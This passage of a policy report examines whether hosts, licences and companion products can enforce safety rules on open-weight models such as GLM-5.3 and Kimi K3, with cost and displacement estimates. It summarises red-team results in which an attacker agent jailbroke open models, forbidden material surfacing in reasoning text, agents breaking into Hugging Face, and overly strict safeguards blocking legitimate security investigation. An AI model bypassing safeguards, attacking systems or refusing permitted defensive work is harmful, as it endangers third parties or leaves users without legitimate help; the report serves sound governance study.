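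A host that tightens its checks catches more misuse, but it also burdens users more, so more of them leave before it can check anything they do.

A host would probably overestimate how many harmful jobs it had stopped. In the example, it would see the harmful jobs on its machines fall from 40 to 8 and could truthfully report an 80 per cent reduction, but about 19 of the 32 missing jobs would be running somewhere it couldn't see.

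Enforcement by hosts also harms some innocent users. If the hosts wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of the 9,460 harmless jobs, they would block about 95 of them, roughly three for every harmful job they caught. Kraakman counted such harm to third parties against a gatekeeping rule. Laidlaw criticises writers who follow Kraakman for still treating users mainly as a source of misconduct and giving little attention to their rights. A host that searches its customers' conversations for signs of burglary also reads the conversations of customers who have done nothing wrong.

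### What is known about displacement

No one has measured displacement for open-weight models. The best evidence comes from other attempts to block access to something online, and their results vary widely.

File sharing is the discouraging case for enforcement through a service. Napster ran a central index that let people find and copy one another's music, and the courts could hold the company responsible because it was operating a service. Napster closed, but Zittrain reports that by most credible accounts unauthorised file sharing grew, on systems that were harder to shut down. One was Gnutella, which needed no central service. America Online, which owned the small company behind it, withdrew Gnutella the day after its release in March 2000. Within a week other programmers had worked out how it functioned and published copies. The alternatives were free, offered much the same music and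 took a few minutes to switch to, so the inequality would predict almost complete displacement.

*No Easy Way Out* (2023) examined a campaign to take down Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment. When the forum became unavailable, its users moved quickly to its channels on the messaging service Telegram but went back as soon as the forum returned. The researchers found no sign that the campaign drove activity to a rival forum. Telegram seems to have been a poor substitute that people used while they waited.

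*The Great Ban* (2024) studied Reddit's closure of thousands of communities at once. Users who stayed on Reddit became 6.6 per cent less toxic on average, although about 5 per cent of all users became markedly more toxic. Many of the toxic users left, and the researchers suspected that they had taken their behaviour to other sites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two banned communities to their new sites and concluded that a ban may produce a smaller but more extreme community. Toxicity rose in only one of the two, so this is a possibility to watch for rather than a general pattern.

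If the same thing happened with AI models, the 12.8 per cent would be too optimistic. The formula counts every harmful use as equally bad, but the users who carry on elsewhere are likely to be more committed and skilled than those who give up, and so to do more damage.

We might also expect more displacement from models than from forums, because a forum is worth less if your friends don't move with you, whereas a copy of Kimi K3 works just as well for one user as for a thousand. The cost of computing power is a reason to expect less, since a music file or a forum account needs hardly any. We can't say which effect is larger without data on where blocked users go, and that data is hard to get. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) studied discussion on Voat of Reddit's restrictions, but could not match accounts across the two sites, and Voat was only one of the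 places people might have gone. A host that closes an account doesn't know where the customer went either.

The forum studies are a reason to doubt that displacement is always total, although some writers treat it that way. *Beyond Training* cites one who concludes that restricting access to open models without also governing hardware just displaces the risk. In the formula, this means setting displacement to 100 per cent, which makes every control at a host useless.

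### Who can afford to be strict?

The hosts in the examples so far have been willing to check. Checking costs money because someone has to build the filters, review flagged cases and answer complaints from customers whose harmless work was stopped. A host that makes a healthy profit can pay for this, and it risks losing its business if it becomes known for helping criminals.

A host without profits or assets has less to fear. Kraakman's 1998 summary explains that the threat of a lawsuit gives people too little incentive to take care if they could never pay the damages. A company with only a website and some rented chips can also close after a scandal and reopen under another name.

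Competition makes this worse when customers think all the hosts are alike. Suppose running a job costs $1 and checking it costs another 5 cents. Competition brings the price down to $1.05, which just covers both. A host that drops the checks can charge $1.04, take the other hosts' customers and make 4 cents profit a job. The others have to drop their checks too or find customers who will pay for checking.

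The lax host also gets everyone the strict hosts turn away. If nine out of ten hosts refuse to help a criminal, the tenth can still provide all the help the criminal wants. The refusals delay the criminal, but what the criminal can eventually do depends on the least strict host rather than the average strictness of all hosts.

A mainstream host loses very little revenue by refusing harmful work. In the earlier example, it would give up at most 40 of its 9,500 jobs, less than half a per cent. But 60 of the 500 jobs that ran elsewhere were harmful, so a business that served only those customers would give up 12 per cent of its work if it followed the same rule. The companies with the largest share of harmful customers therefore have the strongest financial reason to keep them.

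Gatekeepers in finance have similar problems. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) lists three well-recognised flaws. Gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, they may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and they may leave gaps when several work on one transaction. An agent's job may involve a host, a harness maker and a cloud company, and each could assume that another is checking.

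### Can buyers or the law hold a standard?

Competition doesn't always reward the least strict supplier, because buyers may be willing to pay for care. In *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Stephen Choi argued that ordinary contracts often give certifiers, companies that vouch for the quality of what someone else is selling, enough reason to screen well, though he accepted that markets can fail.

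The AI market offers some support. Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that customers often pay for a service that includes capacity, integration with other products and contracts they can trust, as well as the weights. He reports that closed models still handled about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, between May and September 2025, although they cost about six times as much as open ones. Switching models on such a service is easy, so the difficulty of switching can't alone explain this. Some of those buyers surely wanted a more capable model, and the figures don't show how many were paying for trust.

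Even buyers who pay for safety mostly pay to protect themselves. A shop will pay for a host that keeps its data confidential and detects when a hidden instruction has taken over its AI agent. It gains nothing when the same host refuses to help a criminal attack another shop. A host may still have reasons to prevent both, since respectable companies may not want to appear on a customer list next to criminals, and the same monitoring system may catch both problems. But a host could easily protect its customers very well without stopping them from attacking other people.

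The law can give a host a reason to protect people other than its customers by making it liable for harming them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an approach that would make companies liable for foreseeable harm from inadequate safeguards if they distribute or host open models commercially, or sell further training for them. If every host faced the same liability, a host could no longer undercut the others by dropping its safety checks. This works only on hosts that a court can reach and that have money to lose. Who should carry such duties is also disputed.

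A badly designed liability rule can also discourage checking. In the 1990s, American courts heard defamation cases against two online services over messages their users had posted. CompuServe won because the court believed the company could not screen what users uploaded, though Zittrain says this was wrong. Prodigy had advertised itself as suitable for families and did screen messages, so the court treated it like a newspaper publisher and held it responsible. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might now want to become more passive. Congress overrode the decision in 1996. Kraakman describes the same problem inside companies, which may avoid looking for staff misconduct if what they find could be used against them. A host might likewise decide not to read its logs.

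### Are leaky controls worth having?

A control that prevents only an eighth of the harm can still be worthwhile. Most enforcement misses some violations, and people still value it. For example, they use locks even though locks don't stop professional burglars.

Safeguards can help even when users are able to remove them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, though highly motivated criminals remain a concern. Tse and colleagues accept that anyone with the weights can trivially switch off an add-on filter, but they still recommend publishing one because it prevents accidents, deters unsophisticated users and gives other developers something to build on.

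Controls can also delay people they don't stop, which helps most when defenders can use the extra time. For example, if a criminal group needs three weeks to move to a rented cluster and the maker of the vulnerable software fixes the flaw in two, the group's exploit will work only against people who haven't updated. Delay helps much less when only the group knows about the flaw.

A host has account and payment details and perhaps a record of the conversation, which may help investigators afterwards even if the host noticed nothing at the time. Tse and colleagues make a similar case for marking weights so that people can recognise altered copies. A determined user can defeat the marks, but doing so takes effort, which makes anonymous misuse harder.

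*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes combining several weak measures so that no single one has to work every time: warnings that people must acknowledge before downloading, ways for other users to report misuse, reputation systems for developers, and removal of models repeatedly linked to documented misuse.

Safety researchers often compare layered controls to slices of Swiss cheese, as Zhang does. Each slice has holes, but a threat that gets through one may hit the next. If three layers each stop half of all attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in eight gets through. With a free model, the layers often fail together. Someone who moves the model to their own machines escapes the host's filter, identity check and usage limit all at once, so the three layers protect no better against that user than one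 would. An independent layer has to be somewhere the user still needs to go, such as the service that holds the victim's data.

All of these arguments work best when harm adds up gradually. If criminals steal from a thousand people a month, a control that reduces the number to 872 has done some good, even though some criminals got around it.

The case is weaker when a single success would be catastrophic, for example if a model could help someone start a deadly epidemic. Suppose 100 groups each have a 5 per cent chance of causing such a disaster. The probability that at least one succeeds is 99.4 per cent. If a control stopped 13 groups, the probability would still be 98.8 per cent. The control is more useful if each group has only a one in ten thousand chance, because it then reduces the total risk from about 1 per cent to about 0.87 per cent. That reduction is worth having, but few people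 would consider the problem under control.

Both calculations assume that the 13 groups stopped were as dangerous as the rest, but they probably weren't. A control that can be bypassed mainly stops people without much skill, money or patience, who were unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If only five of the 100 groups could cause one, and all five could run the model themselves, stopping 13 of the others would not reduce the risk.

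Another danger is that developers will point to such controls when they decide to publish a more capable model. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. They would suspend any release that crosses a line into unacceptable risk. Because public weights can't be recalled, they want open-weight developers to set that line at a lower level of capability than closed-model developers do.

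## What happened when other free software was controlled through companion products?

Google has published the source code of Android, its phone operating system, since 2008, and it can't recall that code either. Anyone may copy the code, change it and install the result on a phone. A changed version that develops separately is called a fork. Google still has a lot of influence over what runs on most Android phones, because it kept control of several companion products and set conditions on their use.

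### How Google kept its hold on Android

The published code covers a phone's basic functions. Gmail, Maps, YouTube and Google's app store, the Play Store, come in a separate package called Google Mobile Services, which a phone maker can install only under a licence from Google. The package also contains Google Play Services, background software that handles jobs such as notifications and location for other companies' apps. Most developers use these functions instead of writing their own. In April 2022 Google estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of the apps in its store used at least one of them, according to *Appendix E* of a study of phone markets by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Those apps may not work properly on a phone without Play Services, although Google says the figure doesn't reliably show how much work it would take to adapt them.

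Phone makers get the package through a series of agreements. A maker first agrees to meet Google's technical standard for Android, and its phones have to pass a set of tests. It can then license the package, paying a fee for each phone in the UK. Google can pay licensed makers to give its search engine and Chrome browser prominent positions, and can also give them a share of its advertising revenue. The CMA's *Appendix C*, published in October 2025, covers five makers that together had about three-quarters of the UK's Android phones. Each earned at least as much from prominent placement as it paid in fees, even before counting its share of advertising revenue. A maker that leaves therefore loses income as well as apps. By contrast, Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to pay to use Kimi K3.

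Google does a lot of safety work through Android's companion products. It reviews apps before they enter the Play Store and keeps checking them afterwards. In 2025 it refused more than 1.75 million apps that broke its rules and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. Its scanner, Play Protect, also checks apps from other sources. That year the scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside the Play Store, and either warned the user or blocked the app.

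Another service, Play Integrity, helps an app check whether it is running on a genuine, unaltered device. Apps make over 20 billion of these checks a day. Google supplies the result, and the app's developer decides how to respond. A bank, for example, might block its app on altered phones. The owner could still alter the phone but would lose the use of the bank's app.

Google also updates Play Services through the Play Store without waiting for phone makers, many of which update Android slowly or not at all. Google can therefore fix security problems in copies that people already have, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

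### Malware inside and outside the store

Installing an app from outside an official store is called sideloading. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) reports "over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play". The announcement doesn't explain whether this compares the number of malicious apps or the risk of each installation, and Google has a commercial interest in people using its store. The figure also doesn't show that store review cuts malware ninetyfold, because criminals whom the store turns away may distribute their apps elsewhere.

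The count of refused apps is also hard to interpret. In 2024 Google refused 2.36 million apps and banned 158,000 accounts, and both numbers fell in 2025. Google takes this as a sign that its checks discourage criminals, but the numbers would also fall if its reviewers were missing more violations.

On 30 September 2026, Google added another control in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Apps from seven participating stores, including Samsung's and Xiaomi's, must now come from a developer whose identity Google has verified. Simons (2026), in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, reports that Google will start rolling the rule out worldwide in January 2027 and gradually extend it to every source of apps on certified Android devices.

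Users can still install an unregistered app, but they have to change a setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. Google wants the delay to disrupt scammers who talk people into installing malicious apps, since few scammers can keep up the pressure for a whole day. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, notes that people who use ADB, a developer's tool for installing apps from a computer, don't have to wait. The rules are still unpopular with enthusiasts, and 82 per cent of respondents to a poll by the website Android Authority thought the approach was overkill or made Android less open.

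### Who left, and what it cost them

Amazon built a fork of Android called Fire OS, but according to Fortune (2018), Amazon couldn't get any manufacturer to make devices that ran it. A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store on any of its phones had to promise Google not to sell a single device running an unapproved fork. Amazon therefore had to sell its own devices and run its own app store.

Amazon doesn't publish what its app store costs. In 2014 it wrote off about $170 million, mainly for unsold Fire Phones and commitments to suppliers, and then stopped making phones. It kept selling tablets, perhaps because people who want a cheap tablet mostly for reading and watching films need fewer apps than phone users do.

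**Phone makers in China** have managed without Google's package for much longer, because Google doesn't offer the Play Store in mainland China. The makers run their own app stores, and Chinese developers build apps that work without Play Services. The total cost is hard to estimate because it is spread across many companies, including developers who have to adapt their apps for several stores. But no maker had to win back Chinese customers who were used to the Play Store. Several of these makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, include Google's package on phones they sell abroad.

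**Huawei** sold nearly 203 million phones in 2018, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019). It sold phones both abroad, with Google's apps, and in China, where customers had never had those apps. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist, and Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei models. Huawei's consumer business abroad lost at least $10 billion that year because of the sanctions, according to KrASIA's *2020 may prove to be an even greater challenge, says Huawei*, which also links a 13.9 per cent fall in the company's Asia-Pacific revenue to the loss of Google's services.

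Google's products can't account for all of this, since American chipmakers also stopped supplying Huawei. Huawei estimated that the sanctions together cost it $12 billion in expected revenue in 2019, though its actual revenue still rose by 19 per cent (Barrett, 2020, *Huawei blames U.S. ban for $12 billion in lost revenue last year*).

Huawei wrote replacements for Google's apps and background services and promised developers $1 billion to support them. Of this, $800 million was for developers outside China, according to CnTechPost's *Can HMS save Huawei's overseas sales* (2020). The whole programme came to about a tenth of one year's lost overseas sales. Huawei could pay for new software fairly easily, but foreign customers still didn't want a phone without the apps they used.

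Huawei later stopped using Android altogether on its new phones in China. By the end of 2025, its own system, HarmonyOS, had more than 10 million registered developers and over 350,000 apps and services in its store, according to TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026). Huawei spent 192 billion yuan (about $27 billion) on research and development that year, across everything it makes, and few other companies could have paid for seven years of work on a replacement for Android. In June 2026, an executive said that more than 66 million devices ran HarmonyOS 6, making it China's second-largest phone system, as reported in China Daily's *Huawei pioneers fully integrated AI smartphone operating system* (2026).

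Huawei's departure also reduced the reach of Google's scans, which don't cover new phones sold without Google's package. Buyers of those Huawei phones now depend on Huawei's own checks. When a government cuts a company off from a companion product, it may also cut the company's customers off from the product's safety controls.

### The European case against Google

Google said it banned forks because an app written for one version of Android might fail on another. It gave the CMA the example of Symbian, a phone system that had an estimated 73 per cent of the market in 2007 but had almost disappeared by 2013, after splitting into incompatible versions.

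The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), which announced a fine of €4.34 billion, rejected this defence. The Commission found that Google could have set technical requirements for phones carrying its apps without stopping the same makers from selling other phones that ran Android forks. It also objected that Google had required makers that wanted the Play Store to install its search app and Chrome, and had paid some companies not to install rival search apps.

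In 2022 a lower court overturned the part about those payments and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026 (*Google Android*, 2026), so the rest of the decision stands and Google cannot appeal further in the EU courts.

Phone makers can now sell devices running Android forks in Europe alongside ordinary Android phones, though Google still won't license its apps for the forks. That freedom had made little difference by 2022, when the CMA's *Mobile Ecosystems Final Report* found that the Play Store accounted for over 90 per cent of app downloads across Android, Huawei and Fire devices. A maker that switched to a fork would still have lost Play Services and payments from Google.

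The decision still allowed Google to set technical standards for phones that carry its apps, but not to use those apps to control what else a phone maker sold. A dominant model developer would therefore probably have a stronger legal case for requiring hosts to screen use of its own model than for barring them from hosting other developers' models.

### What happened when licences changed

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 resembles licences that other software companies had already tried. Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each gave away a program that businesses use to run their computer systems. Cloud companies and smaller competitors sold services based on these programs, often without paying the company that did most of the development. In response, Elastic and Redis changed their licences to restrict the sale of hosted access, and HashiCorp changed its licence to ban products that competed with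 its own.

The new terms applied only to new versions. Competitors could copy the last version released under the old licence and continue from there, and in each case they announced a fork within about two weeks.

| Program and its use | Licence change announced | Fork announced | First stable version of the fork | Main early backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, for searching large collections of data | 14 January 2021 | OpenSearch, 7 days later | July 2021 | Amazon |
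| Terraform, for setting up cloud systems from written instructions | 10 August 2023 | OpenTofu, 15 days later | January 2024 | Spacelift, env0, Scalr, Harness and Gruntwork |
| Redis, for keeping data in memory so that programs can fetch it quickly | 20 March 2024 | Valkey, 8 days later | April 2024 | Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap |

Amazon could easily afford to maintain a search program. OpenTofu's backers were much smaller, but they sold products that depended on Terraform, and together they promised the equivalent of 18 full-time engineers for at least five years. If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, the pledge comes to $5.4 million a year.

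Nobody has a reliable count of how many users moved, since people can download and run these programs without telling anyone. The Linux Foundation, which now oversees all three forks, reported more than 700 million downloads of OpenSearch by September 2024, but downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, as they are for models.

Many users moved to a fork because their host did. In 2021 Amazon renamed its hosted Elasticsearch service after OpenSearch, a fork of Elasticsearch, and customers who wanted newer versions there got OpenSearch. In 2024 it began selling hosted Valkey, a fork of Redis, for 20 to 33 per cent less than hosted Redis. A host could likewise bring many customers with it if it adopted a safety control, or if it switched to a model whose licence doesn't require one.

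The original companies kept many of their customers. Elastic's revenue rose from $608 million in the financial year that ended in April 2021 to $1.48 billion four years later. We don't know what it would have earned without the fork, but the fork didn't ruin it. Elastic began offering an open-source licence again in 2024, and Redis did the same in 2025. By then OpenSearch and Valkey had their own developers and customers, and both carried on.

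### How far does this apply to model weights?

Forking a model is harder than forking Elasticsearch in one respect. Amazon's engineers could write the next version of Elasticsearch from its source code, but a host building a successor to Kimi K3 would need training data and enormous computing power, which don't come with the weights. The host could retrain K3 for particular tasks, but spending $5.4 million a year on engineering wouldn't produce a new leading model.

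K3 has also never been available under a more permissive licence, so a large host that rejects Moonshot's terms has to offer a different model. If its customers insist on K3, the host is in much the same position as a phone maker that wants the Play Store, and may accept safety conditions to keep its access.

Android also suggests that a control can reach many people by being there from the start. The European Commission found that in 2016 more than 95 per cent of searches on Android devices, which came with Google Search, went through Google. On Windows Mobile devices, which came with Microsoft's Bing, the figure was under 25 per cent. People who chose Windows phones may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large, and changing search engine is easy. The online shop's programmer will probably keep the default too, and leave a coding agent's safety checks on as long as they don't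 get in the way too often.

The comparison is much weaker for someone who wants to misuse a model. Without maintenance, software such as Elasticsearch gradually becomes unsafe as people discover flaws in it, and eventually stops working with newer programs. But a copy of GLM-5.3 will be as good at finding vulnerabilities in five years as it is today. Z.ai could refuse to give a criminal group its next model, but the group would keep the model it already had. That model may become less useful only as software makers fix the flaws it can find.

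A criminal group that runs GLM-5.3 itself also doesn't need an app store or support from other companies. Huawei had to persuade thousands of companies to support its phones because its customers wanted those companies' apps.

The malware figures also come from a different kind of problem. A criminal who writes a malicious Android app has to get it onto the victim's phone, which may have Google's scanner, Play Protect, even if the criminal's own phone doesn't. But a criminal who uses a model to write an exploit can choose the machine that runs the model. The nearest equivalent to Play Protect is security software on the victim's computer, which can block the exploit whichever model helped to write it.

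## Can the companies that host open models enforce safety rules?

Most people who use a model as large as GLM-5.3 send their requests to a host and never download the weights. The host could apply nearly all the controls that a closed model's developer can. But a customer who dislikes those controls can use the same model through another host.

### What a host can do

A host can start by finding out who its customers are. It can ask for just an email address and a payment card, or for company documents and a description of the planned work. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. These checks only cover whoever opens the account, so if that customer resells access, the host doesn't know who is sending the requests.

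The host can also filter requests and answers. Usually a smaller model scores each request for signs of misuse and blocks the worst before they reach the large model. A filter can check answers too, but hosts normally send each answer as the model generates it. The host must therefore either hold text back until the filter has checked enough of it, which causes a noticeable delay, or cut some answers off partway through.

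Security work is especially hard to filter, because looking for a flaw to fix resembles looking for one to exploit. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai designed its filters to distinguish attacks from bug fixing, teaching and authorised testing. Filters often get this wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their overly strict safeguards blocked its requests. According to Axios, it instead used the open-weight GLM-5.2, which was less restricted.

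One request may reveal little, so a host can keep logs and look for patterns, such as an account that probes hundreds of unrelated companies' servers in a week. However, customers with confidential data often want the host to keep nothing, and some hosts promise this. These hosts can still filter each request, but they will miss patterns that only appear over several weeks.

Hosts already limit how much each customer can use, mainly because chips are scarce. Z.ai's documentation for *GLM-5.3* describes a points quota for its coding subscription, with half-price points at quiet times. A limit meant for safety would depend on risk. For example, a host might allow a new account only a few security-related jobs a day until it knew the customer better. In the earlier example, where each attempt at an exploit had a 12 per cent chance of success, cutting a user from ten attempts a day to three would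 lower their daily chance of success from 72 per cent to 32 per cent.

A host that finds misuse can suspend the account. This stops an agent immediately, since the agent can't take another step without the model. But the customer may resume within minutes on another host. Z.ai's service accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and its documentation shows how to connect an existing program by changing the web address, the access key and the model's name. Moving between hosts that accept the same format takes about as much work.

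The host also chooses which version of the model to run. If Z.ai published a corrected GLM-5.3, a host could load it and all its customers would have it from their next request. This is the closest thing to a recall for an open model, but Z.ai can't make a host do it without a contract. Hosts also make their own changes, so two hosts can sell rather different products under the same model name. Featherless' *GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), one host's listing for a smaller model in the same family, gives a limit of about 256,000 tokens per conversation, while APXML's *GLM-5.3 Flash* gives the model's own limit as about a million.

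### What hosts do in practice

Hosts vary in how much they enforce safety rules, and some advertise that they have no safeguards. The best way to compare them would be to send the same set of harmful and harmless requests to the same model on ten hosts and count the requests each host blocked. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

The closest study is Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The security company Superagent carried it out for Ubicloud, which hosts open models. Superagent compared the three open models with Claude Opus 4.8, a closed one. It accessed Kimi and DeepSeek through their developers' own services and Nvidia's Nemotron through Together AI, and added no filters of its own.

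On standard public tests scored out of 100, Kimi and Nemotron were within 1.4 points of Claude, and DeepSeek was 16 points behind. Superagent then had an agent built on GLM-5.2 invent new attacks on each model and adapt them when they failed. Six of 60 attacks on Claude worked, compared with 27 of 64 on Kimi, 31 of 63 on Nemotron and 40 of 63 on DeepSeek.

Many of the open models' failures happened in their reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a request before answering. The final answer would refuse, but the reasoning contained the forbidden material, and the services returned both to the customer. A host that filters only final answers would have missed these cases.

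Superagent thinks Claude did better mostly because Anthropic adds filters to its model, while the open models' services provided something close to the bare weights. This is plausible, but Superagent didn't test Claude without its filters, and better training may explain the difference instead. The samples were small, with about 12 attacks for each kind of failure. The study is weaker evidence about hosts than about models, because Superagent excluded any prompt that a host had blocked. It mentions only three such prompts in the standard tests, all on Moonshot's service. If that is typical, even a developer that hosts its own open model may filter very little.

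A routing service such as OpenRouter could enforce one rule across many hosts, since it handles every request. But it also makes switching hosts easier, because customers don't need to open a new account. If the service automatically retries failed requests with another host, it needs to distinguish a refusal from a technical failure, or it will undo the refusal.

Customers of these services may not care much who made a model. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, describe how Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter for free and anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha. People used it and spent days guessing who had made it. If they will send their work to an anonymous developer, probably not many of them would pay extra for a host with a good reputation.

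### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai used hosting as a safety measure when it released GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said the weights would follow in about two weeks, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Until then, it was the only company running the model, so it had every control described above.

Accounts differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during this period. According to Axios, only the selected security partners had access. But SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* lists Z.ai's paid service, its coding subscription and its programming tool ZCode as ways to use the model before the weights came out. It also notes that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had ranked the model by 18 August.

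The most likely explanation is that ordinary customers used the model with its filters on, while the partners had fewer restrictions. This fits Baptista and Chen's report that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, under a "trusted access" programme that it planned to expand gradually. Z.ai seems to have sought a fairly wide range of applicants. A copy of the application form in Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* is addressed to organisations working in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology, which must include much of the software industry.

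Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement. Trusted access now restricts only what people can do on Z.ai's own service. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the abilities that Z.ai had reserved for verified users. The only remaining protection is the model's trained refusals, and simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in Anthropic's tests. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

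The delay may still have done some good. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that defenders can use the time between a dangerous ability appearing in closed models and the same ability becoming available without safeguards to prepare. Z.ai and several Chinese security teams had used its models to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them decades old. That work began with GLM-5.2, which came out in June, so some maintainers will have had more than 11 days' warning. But 11 days is very little time for everyone else, especially volunteers who have to write a fix and then persuade people to install it.

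Hosting the model first also let Z.ai see how people tried to misuse it and let the company change the model for everyone at once, which it can't do now. A six-month delay would have been much more useful, but competitors would have kept releasing models in the meantime.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before. Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Z.ai's staff, so it isn't disinterested, but he seems to be right.

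### Which hosts need Z.ai's approval

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence. GLM-5.3's licence is nearly the same but adds one condition, which Brand and Lambert quote in full. It applies to any company that runs a Model-as-a-Service business and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $10 billion over any 12 months. Such a company "must pass Z.AI's security review" before making commercial use of the model or anything derived from it. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out, as long as it does so reasonably.

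According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, the licence defines Model-as-a-Service much as Kimi K3's does, with the same exemptions for embedded products and for relaying requests.

The $10 billion threshold is 500 times Moonshot's. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are above it, but Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten and the other specialist hosts are far below it. noze concludes that the licence works like the MIT licence for everyone except the largest cloud companies.

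Even those companies may be able to offer GLM-5.3 without a review. If Microsoft offered GLM-5.3 through Fireworks AI, as it does Kimi K3, Microsoft would probably count as a relay, and Fireworks AI would be too small for the clause to apply. The clause also doesn't affect criminal groups, or a bank or army of any size that runs the model for its own staff.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under the plain MIT licence, according to noze and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Featherless and APXML list the same licence. Any company can therefore sell access to Flash without asking Z.ai. We don't know how dangerous this is, because the published hacking tests used the larger model.

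The review could still improve the largest hosts, but they need it least because they have security teams, reputations to protect and a lot of money to lose in court. Suppose 10 per cent of harmful use passes through them, the review raises the share they detect from 80 to 90 per cent, and 60 per cent of what they block continues elsewhere. The review would then prevent an extra 0.4 per cent of harmful use (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.40). These figures are invented, but realistic ones would have to be very different for the review to be important.

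The condition might even move customers to less careful hosts. Brand and Lambert note that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", although the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law does define. A large company's lawyers could reasonably advise against a model whose use depends on an undefined word and a competitor's judgement. Z.ai also sells hosted access, so it has a commercial reason to approve rivals slowly. Customers who wanted GLM-5.3 would then buy it from Z.ai or from a small host that no one has reviewed.

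A lower threshold, such as $20 million, would be more useful for safety because it would cover many of the specialist hosts. However, Z.ai would have to review far more companies, and the smallest hosts would still fall below the threshold.

### What it costs to run the model yourself

A customer who doesn't like any host's rules can run GLM-5.3 on rented computers. The model needs about 750 gigabytes of memory for its weights, plus more for the conversations it is processing.

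APXML estimates that a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has about 1,015 gigabytes available for a model. This is enough to hold GLM-5.3 and leave about 260 gigabytes for conversations. Developers often store a model at two bytes per weight before compressing it, and at that size GLM-5.3's weights alone would need two such machines.

Rental prices change often and vary between suppliers. In April 2026, Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that about 100 H100s, a slightly older chip, cost around $10,000 a day, or $100 per chip per day ($4.17 an hour). H200s have more memory and usually cost more, so $800 a day for eight of them is probably a low estimate.

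Fixing the checkout bug from the start of the report cost $3.02 through Z.ai's hosted access. At that price, $800 would pay for about 265 such jobs, which is the break-even point.

But an agent sends much of the same text again in every round. Z.ai charges only 26 cents per million for input that it has already processed and kept. If nine-tenths of the job's two million input tokens qualify, and Z.ai charges its usual prices for the rest, the job costs 97 cents:

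(1.8 × $0.26) + (0.2 × $1.40) + (0.05 × $4.40) = $0.97

The break-even point then rises to 826 jobs a day. Hiring an engineer to keep the machine running costs $300,000 a year, or $822 a day, which doubles the break-even point again.

| Assumptions | Cost per day of self-hosting | Host's price per job | Jobs per day to break even | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount for repeated text | $800 | $3.02 | 265 | 0.54 billion |
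| Discount on 90% of input | $800 | $0.97 | 826 | 1.7 billion |
| The same, plus one engineer | $1,622 | $0.97 | 1,676 | 3.4 billion |

The machine also has to be fast enough. To handle 826 jobs a day, it would need to produce 478 output tokens per second around the clock. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's speed as 90 tokens per second, so the machine would have to work on more than five conversations at once. If the jobs all arrived in an eight-hour working day, it would need to handle 16 at once and would sit idle the rest of the time.

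The online shop might have 20 such jobs a day, for which it would pay a host less than $20, about a fortieth of the cheapest rental. The host could therefore be quite strict before the shop would consider running GLM-5.3 itself. The shop is much more likely to switch to another host or a cheaper model. At Featherless's prices, the same job would cost about 11 cents on Flash, if Flash used the same number of tokens.

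Renting a machine makes financial sense for a criminal group if the crime brings in more than the rental costs, even if a host would charge less, because the host may refuse the work at any price. At $800 a day, a month's rental costs $24,000, compared with $15,000 in the earlier example. The large group would have $16,000 left after leaving its host, still four times what it would get by staying. The small group would lose even more than before.

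A group doesn't have to rent for a whole month, though. Anthropic's researcher needed only a day with GLM-5.3 to get the browser attack. If eight H200s were enough for that run, the hardware would have cost about $800. A small group might be able to afford this if it could do one profitable job in a day and already knew how to set up the model. It would also need a company willing to rent it the chips, and rental companies have their own controls.

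### Does expensive hardware keep the largest models out of reach?

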